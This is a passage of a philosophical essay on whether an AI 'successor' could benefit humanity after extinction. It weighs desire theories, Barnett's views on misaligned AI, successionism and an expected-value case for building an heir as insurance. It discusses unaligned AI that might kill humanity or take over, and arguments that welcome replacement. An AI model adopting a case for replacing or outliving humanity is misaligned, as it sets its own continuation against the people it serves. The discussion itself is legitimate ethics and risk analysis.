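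This argument could make the faithful successor's advantage very small. Suppose that a thousand astronomers wanted the catalogue finished and that a million machines want to finish it for them. If the machines succeed, they satisfy 1,001,000 preferences. An indifferent successor whose million machines get something else they want satisfies 1,000,000. If all the preferences are equally strong, the dead astronomers' wishes add only 0.1 per cent, and the indifferent successor could make up the difference by building another thousand machines.

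Defenders of posthumous benefit can't simply reply that the machines feel nothing, because the dead feel nothing either. They can point out that the astronomers were conscious when they formed their wishes and cared how the future went, whereas the machines are never conscious. A desire theorist could count only the desires of beings who are conscious at some point in their existence. This seems reasonable, since otherwise we might have to count the desires of a thermostat. But it brings experience back into a theory that many people adopted because it let them value things besides experience.

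Barnett also thinks that if people controlled powerful AIs, they would mostly use them to make themselves and their families richer and more comfortable. Such wishes end when the people who have them die, so an AI that had served human consumers would have very little left to do for them after humanity went extinct. He adds that most people want to keep natural habitats as they are, whereas an unaligned AI might build on them. One of a faithful successor's main duties could therefore be to leave large parts of the planet alone.

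He doubts, however, that a misaligned AI would have bizarre goals. It would probably learn from huge amounts of human writing and pick up human ideas of what is worth having. If so, a successor might do much of what people wanted without caring that they had wanted it. It might keep the cathedral because it had learned the human preference for old buildings. On the simplest desire theory, the townspeople would benefit as much as if it had kept the cathedral for their sake.

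A common reply to people who welcome replacement is that most of humanity doesn't want it. The American survey in which most people supported a ban on AI smarter than humans is some evidence of this, and so is the ordinary wish to stay alive. Barnett himself says that an AI that shared human preferences would probably try to keep people from dying. So a machine civilization that killed us or stopped us from having children could hardly be called faithful to our wishes, even if it preserved our cathedrals. To be faithful, a successor must have played no part in our extinction.

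*Why I am not a successionist* uses a story about chimpanzees to explain what is wrong with replacing humanity. Chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. Even if the llamas' world contains more happiness, this is quite unlike the chimps' own descendants gradually becoming something new. The essay objects when people choose replacement because the successor would be better, but it accepts that trying to build a worthy AI successor is worthwhile if extinction is nearly inevitable. The chimps can complain that the llamas took away a future the chimps could have had. They would have no such complaint if a disease had already made the last chimps infertile and the llamas had moved in afterwards and tended their graves.

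### An heir as insurance

Erler worries that we might work less hard to prevent extinction if a successor could save something from it. Lavazza and Vilaça seem to him too quick to accept that humanity will end, when the money and skill used to build successors could go into keeping people alive. He also replies on their behalf that it would be irresponsible to make no plans for the worst case. On this view, successors are a kind of insurance policy. Lavazza and Vilaça accept the comparison and say that we can pursue prevention and successors at the same time.

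Whether the policy is worthwhile depends on how the successor compares with survival. Let S be the value of humanity's survival and F the value of extinction with a faithful successor, with extinction without a successor set at zero. Lowering the chance of extinction by d is worth d × S without a successor and d × (S − F) with one. If S is 1,000 and F is 10, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 10 without a successor and 9.9 with one, so the case for prevention is almost as strong. It would be much weaker only for someone who thought that machines without feelings were nearly as good as people. If F were 900, for example, the same cut in risk would be worth 1.

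By the same numbers, we should put only limited resources into a successor. If the chance of extinction is 10%, having a successor ready adds 10% of 10, or 1, in expected value. Lowering the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would add as much. If preparing a successor took more resources than lowering the risk by that amount, it would be a bad use of them, even for someone convinced that the dead can benefit.

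The greater danger is that building the heir could make extinction more likely. Machines able to run a civilization for ten thousand years would be powerful enough to do great damage while people were still alive. With these figures, if building them raised the chance of extinction from 10% to 10.2%, the expected value would fall from 900 with no heir to about 899 with one. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of successors might be able to stop a hostile superintelligence from interfering with the plan. Erler points out that machines able to do this should also be able to stop it from killing us, in which case we wouldn't need an heir.
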